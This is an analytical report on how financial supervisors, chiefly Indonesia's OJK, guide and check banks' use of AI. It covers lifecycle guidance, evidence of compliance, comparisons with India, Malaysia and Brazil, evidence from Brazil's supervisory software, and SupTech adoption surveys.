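OJK expects every bank director to have a basic understanding of AI, including how machine-learning algorithms work, and at least one to have an adequate understanding of its use in banking. It also wants each bank to have an AI committee that advises the board. This can be the IT steering committee described in OJK's 2022 regulation, or a separate committee if the bank uses AI heavily in critical functions.

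The committee's 14 tasks include checking that projects fit the bank's strategy and the law, deciding which models the bank's governance programme covers, referring high-risk uses to the board, and handling incidents. Its members are, at a minimum, the directors responsible for IT and for risk, and the heads of the IT, IT-user, risk, compliance and legal units. AI experts join "if necessary", so a committee of seven could meet OJK's expectation without any member who knows AI well.

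Minutes would show that such a committee exists, but a project that it delayed, changed or refused would be better evidence. An examiner could also ask the director with "adequate understanding" to explain, with no staff in the room, what the chatbot can do without approval and how the bank would switch it off.

OJK says risk staff should assess the impact of each system in four steps: decide when an assessment is due, gather information about the model, weigh its risks against its benefits, and choose and test safeguards. It warns that if several teams share the work without coordinating, they can miss a risk and the bank may accept an unsafe system. It adds that many risk practices "may appear sound in theory but are ineffective in practice".

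When a bank uses an outside supplier's model, OJK lets it focus on how mature the supplier's governance is. That is realistic for a mid-sized bank, but a well-governed supplier can still sell a model that misreads Javanese, so the bank would also need to test the model itself.

### From first idea to shutdown

OJK follows an AI system through seven stages, and the loan assistant can serve as the example.

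At *initiation*, the bank identifies the problem the assistant will solve, estimates the return and decides whether to build or buy. OJK lists six factors for that decision, including control over the model, the performance of outside products and the total cost of ownership. In *design*, the bank documents its data and makes sure the assistant doesn't exclude customers because of ethnicity, sex or disability. It also plans "positive" tests with normal applications and "negative" tests with invalid or unexpected ones, such as a request for Rp5 billion from an applicant who reports zero monthly income.

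OJK's advice for the *model* stage is hard to apply to a rented model. OJK wants the bank to check that the training data reflect the people on whom it will use the system, and suggests limiting the system's use where there are gaps. A bank that trains a scoring model on its own past borrowers can do this, but one that rents a foundation model has at most a general description of the training data. Read strictly, the advice would limit almost every use of a rented model in lending. Banks will probably read it loosely, and an examiner would have little basis for objecting.

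The *testing* requirements are easier to apply to the assistant. The bank should set performance targets before launch and check the assistant against them. OJK also describes validation as comparing the system's output with what people would produce from the same input. The bank could give 200 old applications to two loan officers and to the assistant. Suppose the officers agree with each other on 85% of the cases and with the assistant on 84%. The assistant then behaves much like another loan officer, which is reassuring about its competence, but the comparison can't reveal prejudices that all three share. OJK also wants a review before each update, but the bank can't review updates it doesn't know about.

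At *implementation*, the bank should run a pilot, tell customers clearly that it uses AI, and analyse their feedback. It should require outside vendors to explain how their algorithms work and which criteria they use, and should test the vendors' tools at the start and periodically afterwards. A Jakarta software company could explain the instructions it gives the model, but could only pass on what the laboratory had published about the model itself.

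During *monitoring*, the bank sets limits on how far the data and the model's performance may drift, logs activity automatically and keeps people involved. OJK defines that involvement loosely. Under its guidance, humans should remain part of the decision-making process "or training of AI models", so that the system doesn't run fully automatically. A bank might argue that it meets this standard because its staff helped to adjust the assistant last year. But OJK also says that people should intervene, validate or correct, which suggests something closer to daily oversight. For the chatbot that moves money, it is also unclear whether a customer who types a PIN counts as the human involved.

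At *termination*, the bank withdraws access, archives or deletes data, warns customers, keeps records for auditors and reviews what it learned. If the bank rents the model, the provider may decide when this happens, so the bank should plan for termination before it launches the assistant.

### What would prove compliance

In the chapter that covers these stages, OJK repeatedly tells banks to document what they do, but it doesn't tell them to send it the documents. The audit trail must be available for supervision, law enforcement, disputes and testing, so OJK can see it on request. The table sets out the main expectations, the evidence that would be hardest to produce without doing the work, and the binding rules that OJK could use to insist on it.

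| What OJK expects | Evidence that would show it | Must the bank send it to OJK? | Binding rule behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An up-to-date inventory of models | A dated list that matches the bank's payments to AI suppliers | No | None specific to models, but the data-protection law requires a record of personal-data processing |
| Directors who understand AI | An interview, and minutes that record their questions | No | General rules on directors' duties |
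| A committee that oversees AI | A project that it changed or refused | No | The 2022 IT regulation, for the IT steering committee |
| Targets set before launch and updates | Targets dated before the test, with the full results | No | General IT rules |
| Vendors explained and tested | The bank's own test cases and their results | No | Rules on outside IT providers |
| Continuous monitoring | Alarms, and what staff did about each one | No | General IT rules |
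| An audit trail | Logs from which an examiner can rebuild one loan refusal | No, but it must be available | Article 53 of the 2022 IT regulation |
| Periodic audits of AI | The auditor's working papers, as well as the report | No | Rules on internal audit and IT |

If the chatbot begins to pick the wrong payee after an update, the bank could reasonably think that the binding duty to report a disrupted service doesn't apply, because the service is still running. OJK might then learn of the fault from customers' complaints.

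Two of these checks are especially quick. An examiner can compare the inventory with a year of invoices and ask for an explanation if, for example, the bank paid four AI suppliers but listed two. The examiner can also pick one refused application at random and ask the bank to reconstruct the decision by the afternoon. Neither check needs an AI specialist, but a clever bank with a badly designed assistant could still pass both.

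### Who does the checking

OJK begins Chapter 7, "Supervision and Audit", by explaining how banks can audit their own AI. The audit should give reasonable assurance that the AI learned from representative and credible data, that its processing is transparent, that someone can explain its output, and that its results are broadly predictable. An auditor could work towards all of these for a scoring model built in the bank, but an honest auditor would have to decline to give assurance about the training data of a rented foundation model.

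OJK tells auditors not to worry too much, since they faced similar difficulties when banks first adopted cloud services. It doesn't expect them to be AI experts, and directs them to look at governance, risk management and how AI fits into the bank's systems. A specialist can audit the algorithm. The comparison with cloud services is fair for controls, because an auditor who can check who has access to a server can also check who may raise a chatbot's transfer limit. It fits the model's behaviour less well, because that can change without notice.

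OJK also notes that widely accepted audit tools and methods are still scarce and that internal auditors have few chances to train. It offers several frameworks. In one, by Sandu, Wiersma and Manichand (2022), auditors first ask for proof that a system has named owners, validators and users, each with a clear role. Others come from ISACA, an association of IT auditors, and the IIA, the internal auditors' professional body. Having a choice lets a small bank use a simple method, but OJK would struggle to compare 93 audits that used different ones.

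A bank whose internal auditors can't audit its AI may hire an outside accountant, who must be on OJK's register and competent to do the work. The head of internal audit remains responsible, and an independent outsider should review the arrangement from time to time. The register may be the most useful part for OJK, because OJK decides which accountants can take on the work.

### Fintech firms and insurers

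Before OJK wrote its guidance for banks, it worked with fintech industry associations to issue a code of ethics for responsible and trustworthy AI in 2023, which it has since updated. Under the 2023 principles, AI should be consistent with Pancasila (Indonesia's founding state philosophy), beneficial, fair and accountable, transparent and explainable, and robust and secure. The code may persuade firms that value their standing in an association, but it gives online lenders that already ignore the association little reason to comply.

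Jumar (2026) reports in *OJK Ingatkan Risiko Penggunaan AI dalam Proses Underwriting dan Klaim Asuransi* that OJK warned insurers in November 2026 against relying entirely on AI for underwriting (deciding whom to insure and on what terms) or for assessing claims. Sumarjono, who heads the OJK department that supervises insurance, described three forms of human oversight. People can approve each important decision, watch the system and step in when necessary, or set its goals and limits.

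These forms require very different amounts of work. An insurer that lets AI pay small motor claims by itself while a supervisor watches a dashboard is using the second form. But Sumarjono also said that final decisions still need human consideration, which sounds like the first, so an insurer could cite Sumarjono's remarks to support either form.

Even when a person approves every claim, the approval can be a formality. An employee who signs off 240 claims in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each. OJK could ask insurers how many AI recommendations their staff received and how many they changed. If a typical AI is wrong on 1% of claims, attentive staff should change about 50 in 5,000. An insurer whose staff changed only three either has an unusually accurate system or is not really checking. A more direct test is to plant errors in 50 claims and count how many the staff catch.

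OJK's reminder is moral suasion, so OJK can't punish a firm just for ignoring it. Its binding IT rules for banks govern where an AI tool runs and who supplies it, but they don't set limits on the errors it may make.

### The supervisors' meeting in Bali

Indonesia has also brought the subject to other supervisors. From 28 September to 1 October 2026, OJK and Bank Indonesia hosted two events in Bali: a meeting of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, and the 24th International Conference of Banking Supervisors. About 300 delegates from more than 60 countries attended, according to *OJK dan BI Soroti Risiko Baru Perbankan Global, dari Kripto hingga AI* (Mayasari, 2026).

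Friderica Widyasari Dewi, who chairs OJK, said afterwards that new technology, including crypto-assets and "frontier artificial intelligence", brought both opportunities and challenges for bank supervision. She said Indonesia wanted to widen the business open to its banks while keeping regulation in balance with the new risks. Her remarks show that OJK's leaders, as well as its technical staff, were thinking about frontier models, but they are general and don't indicate what the Basel Committee thinks banks should do about AI. The contacts may be of more practical benefit, because an authority with a handful of AI specialists gains a lot if one of them can call a colleague abroad who has already examined the same provider's service.

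### How far Indonesian banks have got

The latest evidence on the banks is a survey of 91 people from 35 financial institutions by PERBANAS, an association of Indonesian banks, with IBM and a partner, K&A. *Risiko Kebocoran Data Jadi Tantangan Utama Adopsi AI di Perbankan* (Disa, 2026) reports that 82% named data privacy as a main risk in adopting AI, 44% named cybersecurity and 41% named regulatory compliance. The survey also found that AI governance in banking was not yet mature, about a year and a half after OJK published its guidance.

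An unfavourable result is more believable than a flattering one would be, because bankers have little reason to exaggerate their own weakness in a paper that carries their association's name. It doesn't show that the guidance failed, because governance may have been much worse in early 2025, and nobody appears to have measured it the same way then. OJK's guidance cites an August 2024 study involving the chamber of commerce Kadin, in which 61% of financial institutions thought they had strong technology for generative AI. That study asked about technology, so it can't serve as a starting point for governance. Together, the two results suggest that institutions felt ready to use AI some time before they felt ready to govern it.

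The sample is small. If the 91 people were a random sample, the 82% would have a margin of error of about eight points. But colleagues at one bank tend to give similar answers, and if everyone at each institution gave the same answer, the effective sample would be 35 and the margin about 13 points. Privacy would still be far ahead of the other two risks. Even if all 35 institutions were commercial banks, they would be fewer than four in ten of the 93 in OJK's own survey, and banks already interested in AI were probably the most likely to reply.

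IBM has a commercial interest in the answers. The survey's theme was "digital sovereignty", meaning an organisation's control over its own data and systems, and 73% of respondents called it relevant to banks' plans for the next 12 to 24 months. IBM sells software for this purpose, and two weeks after the survey came out it promoted *The Digital Sovereignty Index* (2026), a marketing campaign. A questionnaire about sovereignty may well lead respondents to think of data leaks before unfair loan refusals.

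One result from that campaign is nonetheless relevant to OJK. IBM found that 82% of respondents were confident they could prove their control, but only 26% could meet what it considers the strongest standard of proof. IBM chose the standard and sells help in meeting it, so the size of the gap may be overstated. Some gap is plausible, though, because banks that believe they have an inventory of AI models often discover what is missing when somebody asks to see it.

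Toto Prasetio, who leads technology and security at PERBANAS, called for closer alignment between banks, regulators, industry associations and technology partners, according to Disa. An association could help a little by agreeing on one form for the model inventory. This would save banks work, and OJK could ask for the same form later.

### India, Malaysia and Brazil

India has gone into more detail than Indonesia about what banks should show their supervisor. In August 2025, a committee set up by the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, published the FREE-AI framework, which makes 26 recommendations. The committee recommended that each regulated firm have a board-approved AI policy and an inventory of its models, uses, dependencies and risks, updated at least every six months and open to inspection. The committee also proposed a sector-wide repository so that the Reserve Bank could see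 where firms depend on the same supplier.

The committee also recommended that firms report AI incidents and that the Reserve Bank treat early, good-faith reports with tolerance. A bank that expects a fine for reporting a chatbot's mistake has a reason to label it as something else. But a tolerant supervisor might also excuse banks that report the same mistake every quarter.

A committee made these recommendations, and the Reserve Bank could punish an Indian bank for ignoring one only after writing it into its own directions. The Reserve Bank's survey for the report found that only about a fifth of 612 regulated firms were using or developing AI, so most of the others would have had little to list in an inventory.

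Malaysia's central bank, Bank Negara Malaysia, published a discussion paper on AI in finance in August 2025 and asked for comments. Its binding policy on technology risk continued to apply to AI as it does to other software. In Brazil, the useful rule is a 2021 regulation on cybersecurity and cloud services rather than AI. It requires banks to notify the central bank within ten days of contracting an important data-processing or cloud service.

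The table compares these documents as their issuers first published them.

| Country and document | Binding? | Inventory of AI required? | Reports to the supervisor? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, bank guidance (2025) | No, but it builds on binding rules | Expected, and the bank keeps it | None under the implementation chapter | The bank's auditors or registered accountants, and OJK if it examines |
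| India, FREE-AI report (2025) | No | Recommended, with updates every six months | Recommended for incidents | Internal auditors, outside auditors for high-risk uses, and the Reserve Bank |
| Malaysia, discussion paper (2025) | No | None set by the paper | None set by the paper | Bank Negara Malaysia, under its existing technology rules |
| Brazil, cybersecurity and cloud rule (2021) | Yes | No | Yes, for important contracts | The central bank |

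None of the three AI documents is binding, consistent with the World Bank's finding that most emerging-market authorities were in no hurry to write special AI rules. Advice is quicker to write and easier to change than regulation, and a regulation drafted for the chatbots of 2023 would have been of little use for agents that make payments. But because the documents are only advice, the supervisor can't count on receiving anything from firms.

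Brazil's rule shows how a supervisor can get information without defining AI. If the Jakarta bank were in São Paulo and treated its rented model as an important data-processing service, it would have to notify the central bank of the contract within days. But the notice wouldn't describe how the loan assistant behaves. The bank also judges which contracts are important, so it might never report a small subscription that was paid for by credit card and later connected to customers' accounts.

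## What have past supervisory-technology projects achieved?

Since the end of 2010, Brazil's central bank has used software to search the figures that banks report for early signs of trouble. Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik (2025), in *The disciplining effect of bank supervision*, found that after supervisors followed up the software's warnings with banks, those banks admitted to more bad loans and lent less to weak borrowers, although nobody had fined them. Degryse and colleagues knew of no earlier study of how supervisory software affects lending. For most other projects, the only available test is whether they are still in use.

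### How Brazil's warning system works

Inspectors visit each Brazilian lender every one to three years, depending on its importance. Between visits, the software checks the figures each lender reports. It compares them with the lender's own past figures, so a capital buffer that shrinks quickly might trigger a warning even if it is still above the legal minimum. It also compares similar lenders, and might flag a bank whose profits fell when its regional rivals' did not. It also looks for contradictions, such as branch deposits that don't add up to the total the parent bank reported. These examples are hypothetical because the central bank keeps its exact procedures confidential.

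Analysts in the monitoring department receive the warning, describe the concern and pass it to the lender's supervisors. The supervisors then decide how to respond, with options ranging from an exchange of emails to a visit. The response stays private, carries no penalty and doesn't oblige the lender to raise capital. Half of the concerns took 25 days or less to resolve, though some slow cases pulled the average up to about 50 days.

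The study covers 1,285 banks and other lenders that lend to companies. Between 2010 and 2022, supervisors followed up a warning at 204 of them, and more than once at 30 of those. There were at least 239 cases, or about 20 a year. Around 60% of the concerns were about rule breaches, and the rest were about inconsistent reports.

### Comparing flagged and unflagged banks

A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because bad loans rise at every bank in a recession. Degryse and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change at unflagged banks from the change at flagged ones:

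effect = (flagged after − flagged before) − (unflagged after − unflagged before)

Suppose bad loans at flagged banks rise from 4.0% of assets to 5.2%, while at the others they rise from 4.0% to 4.4%. The estimated effect is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8 percentage points. The full version is a regression on monthly data:

*y* = *β* × Post + *δX* + *α*(bank) + *α*(month) + error

Here *y* is an outcome such as bad loans as a share of assets. Post equals one for the 24 months after a bank's first warning and zero otherwise, so *β* is the effect of the warning. *X* contains bank features that change over time, such as size and capital. The bank term removes permanent differences between banks, and the month term removes anything that affected all banks at once.

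The lending analysis used the central bank's credit register, which records almost every company loan above 5,000 reais (about $875). This allowed a much closer comparison, between banks lending to the same company. For example, a furniture maker might borrow from two banks, only one of which has received a warning. If the flagged bank cuts the firm's credit that quarter and the other doesn't, a fall in the firm's own demand for loans can't explain the difference. The analysis left out government-funded loans, about half of the total, because banks don't set most of their terms.

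| Outcome after a warning | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Bad loans that the bank reports | Up about 20% |
| Provisions (money set aside for expected losses) | Up about 20% |
| Capital and total lending | No clear change |
| Credit to firms already behind on payments | Down 3–5% |
| Interest rates for those firms | Up about 10% |
| Length of loans to those firms | About 15% shorter |
| Those firms' jobs and revenue | Down about 1% |

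The changes for firms behind on payments are measured relative to better borrowers. A 10% rise in the interest rate means a 30% rate would become about 33%.

Reported bad loans rose mostly because banks became more honest about them. After a warning, banks lowered their credit ratings of their riskiest borrowers, bringing them closer to the ratings that other banks gave the same firms. The loans had probably been bad for some time before the banks reported them.

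The estimates are imprecise. Bad loans averaged about 4% of assets, and a warning added 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.4 points, equivalent to an increase of 5% to 35%. Credit to weaker firms fell by 2.6% in the version with the strictest controls, with an interval from almost nothing to 5%. Earlier studies of on-site inspections found cuts of 20% and 60% in credit to unproductive borrowers, so emailed warnings seem to reduce such lending much less than inspections do.

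The effect also wears off, and after 15 to 18 months flagged banks no longer differed detectably from the others. For a lender inspected every three years, the effect of one warning would last about half the time between inspections.

### Why did the banks respond?

Degryse and colleagues attribute the results to moral suasion. A bank that hears from its supervisor learns what the supervisor considers risky and revises its guess about how much the supervisor can see. The other usual explanations fit poorly. The warnings didn't require more capital, and thinly capitalised banks didn't react more than well-capitalised ones. Investors and customers never heard about the warnings, so they couldn't pressure the bank.

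The lending results are the most persuasive evidence. Banks became stricter with borrowers who were behind on payments, even though very few of the warnings were about loans and supervisors didn't tell banks to cut credit to anyone. The results held when Degryse and colleagues excluded the banks with loan-related warnings.

When supervisors followed up a warning at one bank, unflagged banks in the same municipality also raised their reported bad loans by about 12% and their provisions by about 10%. Bankers in the same town talk to one another, and may conclude that supervisors will contact them next. If this is right, each follow-up also makes nearby banks somewhat more disciplined, which helps a supervisor with few staff.

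The study also found clear effects when supervisors were experienced but not when they were inexperienced, for rule breaches but not for inconsistent reports, and for banks in cities without a central bank office but not for those in cities with one. All three differences fit the idea that banks respond to a well-explained concern from a supervisor they had underestimated.

These three comparisons are weaker than they look. For bad loans, the estimate is 0.8 points (standard error 0.3) with experienced supervisors and zero (standard error 0.4) with inexperienced ones. If the two estimates are independent, the gap between them is only about 1.6 times its own standard error, so it could plausibly be due to chance. The gap between breaches of rules and inconsistent reports is about as uncertain. The bad-loan estimates by distance from a central bank office are too imprecise to show any gap.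 Experience probably matters, since it takes judgement to turn a software alert into a question that worries a bank, but the study is too imprecise to show how much it matters.

The term "moral suasion" may also understate the pressure on the bank. The email came from an authority that regularly inspects the bank, controls its licence and already holds its accounts. The Brazilian results show that a supervisor can change behaviour without using its penalties, but not that a supervisor without penalties could do the same.

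### How far to trust the study

The flagged banks were larger than the others and had less capital and lower profits, so the central bank's selection wasn't random. Software also flags a bank because something in its figures has changed. If the bank's borrowers had started to struggle that month, its bad loans would have risen even without an email.

Degryse and colleagues tested for this in several ways. Bad loans at flagged and unflagged banks followed similar paths in the months before a warning, and invented warning dates produced no effect. The results held when they matched each flagged bank with a similar unflagged one, and when they compared it only with banks that received their first warning more than two years later. The last check is useful because every bank in it eventually received a warning.

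None of these checks rules out a shock that arrived in the same month as the warning. However, the flagged bank's credit ratings moved closer to those that other banks gave the same borrower, which is some evidence against such a shock. If the borrower had got into trouble that month, its other banks would have downgraded it too, and the ratings would not have converged.

The study also can't separate the effect of the software from that of the people who used it, because it measures what happens when a supervisor contacts a bank after an alert and has no comparison with supervisors who worked without the software. A good analyst with a spreadsheet might have found some of the same banks. The data are confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the work, and one of the three authors, Bernardus Van Doornik, works at the central bank.

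Stricter lending isn't always an improvement. Some of the firms that lost credit were probably beyond saving, but others may have been a few months from recovery. The average loss to the firms that lost credit was small, and the study found no harm to the typical company that borrowed from a flagged bank.

### ADAM and Brazil's other prototypes

In a later programme, the central bank developed roughly 40 AI prototypes, ten of which have led to tools in regular use, according to Boeddu and colleagues. One of these tools, ADAM, searches a lender's credit portfolio for loans on which the lender may have recognised too little expected loss. It can analyse up to three million credit exposures, and supervisors then consider the results.

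ADAM doesn't appear to be the software in the study. The study's software dates from 2010 and flags whole institutions based on their reported positions, whereas ADAM looks at individual exposures. The 20% rise in reported bad loans therefore isn't evidence about ADAM, even though both tools are meant to make banks admit losses sooner.

A tool that scans millions of loans still leaves people with many flagged loans to check. Suppose 0.5% of three million loans, or 15,000, have provisions that are too low. A tool that catches 80% of them finds 12,000. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the other loans, it adds 59,700 false alarms, so only one flag in six is correct. Checking all 71,700 flagged loans at ten minutes each would take about ten people a year, at 150 working days per person. The supervisor would have to start with the largest loans, or ask the bank to explain the pattern instead of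 each case. These error rates are invented, but any search for a rare problem in a huge portfolio has the same difficulty.

Another tool, AXIS, uses language models to extract the independent auditors' reports from PDF financial statements and carry out specific regulatory tasks on them. The central bank has also found that giving each AI agent one narrow task works better than giving one agent several.

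Ten out of 40 may be a reasonable return, because prototypes cost less than finished systems and are built to test whether an idea works. If every prototype reached use, the supervisor would probably be trying only safe ideas. Some of the other 30 may still be in development, so the final success rate will be at least a quarter.

Brazil also had arrangements that many authorities lack. A committee drawn from the main departments decides which prototypes to pursue and helps teams get the data and people they need. The central bank had to change its own rules before it could process data for AI on outside cloud services. Without that backing, a team might have built a working model but been unable to run it.

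### The Philippines, Mexico, Rwanda and Indonesia

Other emerging markets have built systems that are useful in quite different ways, though none has evidence on banks' behaviour comparable to Brazil's.

The RegTech for Regulators Accelerator (R2A) began in 2016 with money from the Gates Foundation, Omidyar Network and the US government's aid agency. It worked with the Philippine central bank, Bangko Sentral ng Pilipinas, and with CNBV, which supervises Mexico's banks and securities markets. Each authority described a problem, and technology companies built prototypes to solve it.

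The Philippine central bank tried linking directly to banks' computers to collect their reports, in place of files that staff prepared and checked by hand. It also tried a chatbot for customers with complaints about their banks, which went into public service as BSP Online Buddy, or BOB. The chatbot was easier to introduce because the central bank could launch it alone, whereas a reporting link is of little use until banks have adapted their own systems.

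In Mexico, the accelerator worked on a prototype that would let CNBV collect more detailed data from the firms it supervises and search that data for signs of money laundering. It is unclear how much CNBV's examiners came to rely on it. Such tools need a steady supply of data in a common format and examiners with time to follow up on what the software finds.

Because donors paid for the accelerator, its budget is a poor guide to what either authority would have had to spend alone. Donors usually pay for the prototype, and the authority then has to fund maintenance, security and staff every year.

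Rwanda's central bank went further than either. Its electronic data warehouse collects data directly from the computer systems of the firms it supervises, so they no longer have to fill in most reports. The system covers more than 600 institutions and was designed to collect data from banks daily and from mobile-money operators every 15 minutes. Rwanda is small, and its determined central bank could do this partly because it had few large banks to persuade. But the system couldn't collect data directly from the many small savings cooperatives that still kept their accounts by hand, and these served many of the poorest customers.

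OJK has built the foundations for something like Brazil's system. Since 2018 it has run SLIK, a credit register where lenders report their borrowers' loans and repayments. Another system, OBOX, gives OJK more detail on banks' transactions than their regular reports do. Examiners can analyse data from both systems between visits. It is unclear whether OBOX has helped them find problems sooner, but an evaluation like the Brazilian one could test this. OJK has the two main types of data needed, dated supervisory actions and a credit register that shows how each bank's lending changed afterwards.

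Smaller projects can also produce results. CGAP's *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion* describes a pilot with the Reserve Bank of India's innovation hub that used language-processing software to find harmful, unregulated lending apps, which then went on a watch list. The outcome is easy to check because each app is either on the list or not. The pilot also didn't need cooperation from the lenders, who were unlikely to report themselves.

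None of these projects is a good guide to cost. At the top of the range, the European Central Bank completed a procurement worth more than €200 million for its supervisory technology in 2022, according to a Global Government Fintech article that Degryse and colleagues cite. A chatbot or a search for illegal apps costs a tiny fraction of that, but it also brings little benefit if nobody acts on the results.

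### How many supervisors use such tools?

The *State of SupTech Report 2025* is the source of two widely quoted figures, 85% of authorities in advanced economies and 53% in emerging markets. CGAP describes them in its summary as the shares that use AI-powered SupTech, but in its main text, citing the report, as the shares that use SupTech of any kind.

The figures almost certainly count all SupTech, not only AI tools. Cambridge SupTech Lab's *State of SupTech Report 2024* (2024) gave the previous year's shares as 75% and 58%, and defined them as authorities with one or more SupTech applications in operation. Other results also make it unlikely that 53% were already using AI-powered supervisory tools. CGAP reports from the 2025 survey that 30% of 120 emerging-market authorities were piloting AI tools or using them on a limited basis, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey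 found a similar share.

| Survey | Advanced economies | Emerging markets | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | | | 19 points |
| 2023 | | | 25 points |
| 2024 | 75% | 58% | 17 points |
| 2025 | 85% | 53% | 32 points |

In 2024 the Cambridge SupTech Lab described the gap in SupTech adoption as steadily narrowing, but it had widened the year before, and by 2025 it was the widest of the four years. Emerging-market supervisors probably didn't abandon their tools. The share of them using SupTech fell from 58% in 2024 to 53% of 120 authorities in 2025, but the estimated number of users rose from about 50 to about 64. The 2024 estimate is based on the survey's 127 respondents and a slightly smaller sample from the same survey, about two-thirds of which came from emerging markets. The share most likely fell because the survey reached more authorities that had no tools. The Lab also changed its definition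 of SupTech in 2024, which makes earlier years harder to compare.

One working application is also a low bar, because a web page that rejects a report with a missing column would count as much as a system like Rwanda's. Central Banking's *Supervisors widely use suptech tools for data collection and validation* found that 21 of 33 supervisory institutions used SupTech in 2025. Of those 21, 20 used it to collect and check data, and 17 used it to analyse data. AI was much less common. *AI for Risk-Based Supervision*, a World Bank paper by Dohotaru, Prisacaru and colleagues (2025), cites an earlier Cambridge survey in which the most advanced generation of tools, including generative AI, made up only 7.6% of implementations.

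Supervisors who use SupTech generally report that it helps. In the 2024 survey, 82% of respondents said it made them better at detecting and reducing risks, and 77% said it improved their data. In 2025, 62% of emerging-market authorities reported better risk detection. But these are the opinions of people who chose the tools, requested the funding and would have to explain a failure. The Brazilian study is stronger evidence than these surveys combined because it examined what banks did.

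### Why prototypes fail to reach use

A prototype can succeed under conditions that won't last. For example, OJK might build a tool to sort customer complaints. An analyst could test it on 500 old complaints, after correcting the spelling and removing duplicates, and find that it puts 90% of them in the right category. In daily use, the tool would receive blurred photographs, half a page of Javanese and three copies of the same message. Somebody would also have to connect it to the complaints system, protect customers' data and decide who reads urgent cases on a Saturday, but the analyst who built it would have gone back to other work.

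Authorities also told Boeddu and colleagues that some of them lacked the data systems, computing power or staff to make even a promising prototype fit for regular use. Only three of the 27 authorities in the World Bank survey had adopted AI for core supervisory work, and none of the three was African. Some authorities decided not to build prototypes until their databases were in order, which may save them from building tools they can't supply with data.

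Other supervisors avoid the prototype stage by using generative AI that comes inside software they already have. This is quick to put into use and is a reasonable way to summarise a recovery plan, but it won't produce a tool like ADAM, which depends on the supervisor's own records.

*Making suptech work* (Gambacorta, Lauridsen and colleagues, 2025) studied 112 authorities to find out what separates those with many working tools from those with few. Each authority reported its progress on 104 possible uses of SupTech. On average, authorities had 4.7 uses at the proof-of-concept stage (testing whether an idea is feasible), 2.8 at the working-prototype stage and 6.9 in full use. However, many authorities reported no uses at all, while one had 45 tools in use.

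These figures cannot be used to calculate a success rate (the result would exceed 100%), because working tools accumulate over the years while abandoned prototypes drop out of the survey. Counting failures requires following the same projects over time, which is why Brazil's figure of ten out of 40 is unusually informative.

Authorities reported about eight obstacles on average, three in designing tools and nearly five in deploying them. Early on, the usual questions are whether the data exist and whether the law allows the idea. Later, poor data, a shortage of technical staff and small budgets matter more. Consumer protection tools were mostly still experimental, and deployment was slower still for newer subjects such as cyber risk. Consumer protection and cyber risk are both close to the supervision of AI.

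Authorities with institution-wide strategies for digital transformation, data and SupTech had about 20 more tools in use than those without. Having a dedicated SupTech unit was the factor most strongly linked to the number of working tools. About half of the authorities had such a unit, and only a quarter had a SupTech strategy.

An authority shouldn't expect to gain 20 tools by writing three strategies. The survey covers only one point in time, and an authority with money, skilled staff and an interested governor is likely to have both the strategies and the tools. The dedicated unit is a more believable cause, because it makes someone responsible for maintaining a tool after its inventor has moved on. Brazil's committee and technology office do similar work.

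Buying the finished product is another obstacle. In the 2024 Cambridge survey, 44% of authorities named procurement as a key problem, and 87% of the 23 SupTech vendors surveyed agreed. Authorities in advanced economies named it more often (58%) than those in emerging markets (39%), perhaps because richer authorities have longer procedures or try to buy more. Nearly a third of all authorities had no dedicated budget for SupTech. A team can often pay for an experiment with small discretionary funds, but a permanent system needs a tender and a line in next year's budget.

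Many authorities also start with weak data. Dohotaru and colleagues report that supervisors in many developing countries normally receive reports by email, sometimes in personal accounts. Most reports follow fixed templates, so a supervisor who sees an odd total has to write to the bank for the details. The answers arrive by email in different formats and end up on individual computers, where no software can search them together.

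Supervisors' manuals can also make new tools harder to adopt. Dohotaru and colleagues describe a circular problem in which a manual can't mention tools that the authority doesn't have, while a new tool makes little sense in a procedure written for old ones. An examiner whose manual requires a ten-page memo for each bank will write it whether or not the software has already found the problem. Some staff then turn to free chatbots to save time, which can expose confidential data.

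### What Brazil had that AI supervision lacks

The Brazilian system could start with data the central bank already received. Lenders have to file balance sheets every month or quarter in a format the software can read and check. A separate credit register records individual loans, which Degryse and colleagues needed to find out whether lending had changed. No comparable data exist for AI, because most supervisors still don't collect any on how firms use it.

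| For loans, Brazil's supervisors have | For AI in banks, supervisors have |
|---|---|
| Reports every month or quarter, required by law | Occasional surveys, mostly voluntary |
| Rules on what counts as a bad loan | No agreed definition of a chatbot error |
| Many banks reporting the same figures | Banks that count and name their systems differently |
| Other banks' ratings of the same borrower | Usually one bank's model judging each application |
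| Defaults, which eventually expose a false report | Wrong refusals, which may never come to light |

The three checks in the Brazilian software would work on AI if banks reported a few figures. Each month, banks could tell OJK how many recommendations the AI made and how many of them staff changed, the same counts OJK could ask of insurers. OJK would have reason to question a bank if the share of recommendations its staff changed fell from 10% to 2% in one month, or if that share was 1% when similar banks changed 8%. It would also have reason to question a bank that reported 4,000 recommendations but had received 9,000 applications and claimed that the assistant read them all.

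A warning of this kind would not identify what was wrong with the model. Brazil's software often didn't identify the cause of a problem either, but it showed supervisors where to look, and they learned the rest by asking the banks. The banks' reaction suggests that a well-aimed question about an AI system might also make a bank more careful with its other systems, although nobody has tested this.

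Figures on AI would be easier to manipulate than figures on loans. A bank can delay admitting that a loan is bad, but the borrower will eventually stop paying and the loss will appear in its accounts. When a bank wrongly refuses an applicant, no loss appears, and its records make the refusal look sensible. OJK would still need paired applications to find unfair refusals.

Supervisors would also find it harder to act in time. In Brazil, a typical concern took 25 days to resolve, which is quick for a two-year loan. But a bank can change its chatbot's instructions in an afternoon, and a provider can replace the model without telling anyone. The version that caused a problem might no longer exist by the time an analyst had noticed an odd monthly figure and passed on the concern, and the bank had replied.

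## Can guidance change risk when nobody audits compliance?

OJK lacks the kind of data on AI that Brazil's supervisors have on loans, so it influences how banks use AI mainly through guidance. No published study appears to measure how such guidance alone affects banks' AI. But researchers have studied firms whose rules stayed the same while inspectors left, arrived or became harder to fool. Their results suggest that guidance alone will improve the controls a bank wants for its own reasons but do little for the others.

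### Why it might work

The board of the mid-sized Jakarta bank may want to control its loan assistant but not know where to start. OJK's guidance lists tests to run before launch, people to involve and records to keep, which saves the bank a consultant's fee and helps it avoid some mistakes. Firms seem to want this kind of help, since 69% of those in a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey named clearer regulatory guidance as a top priority.

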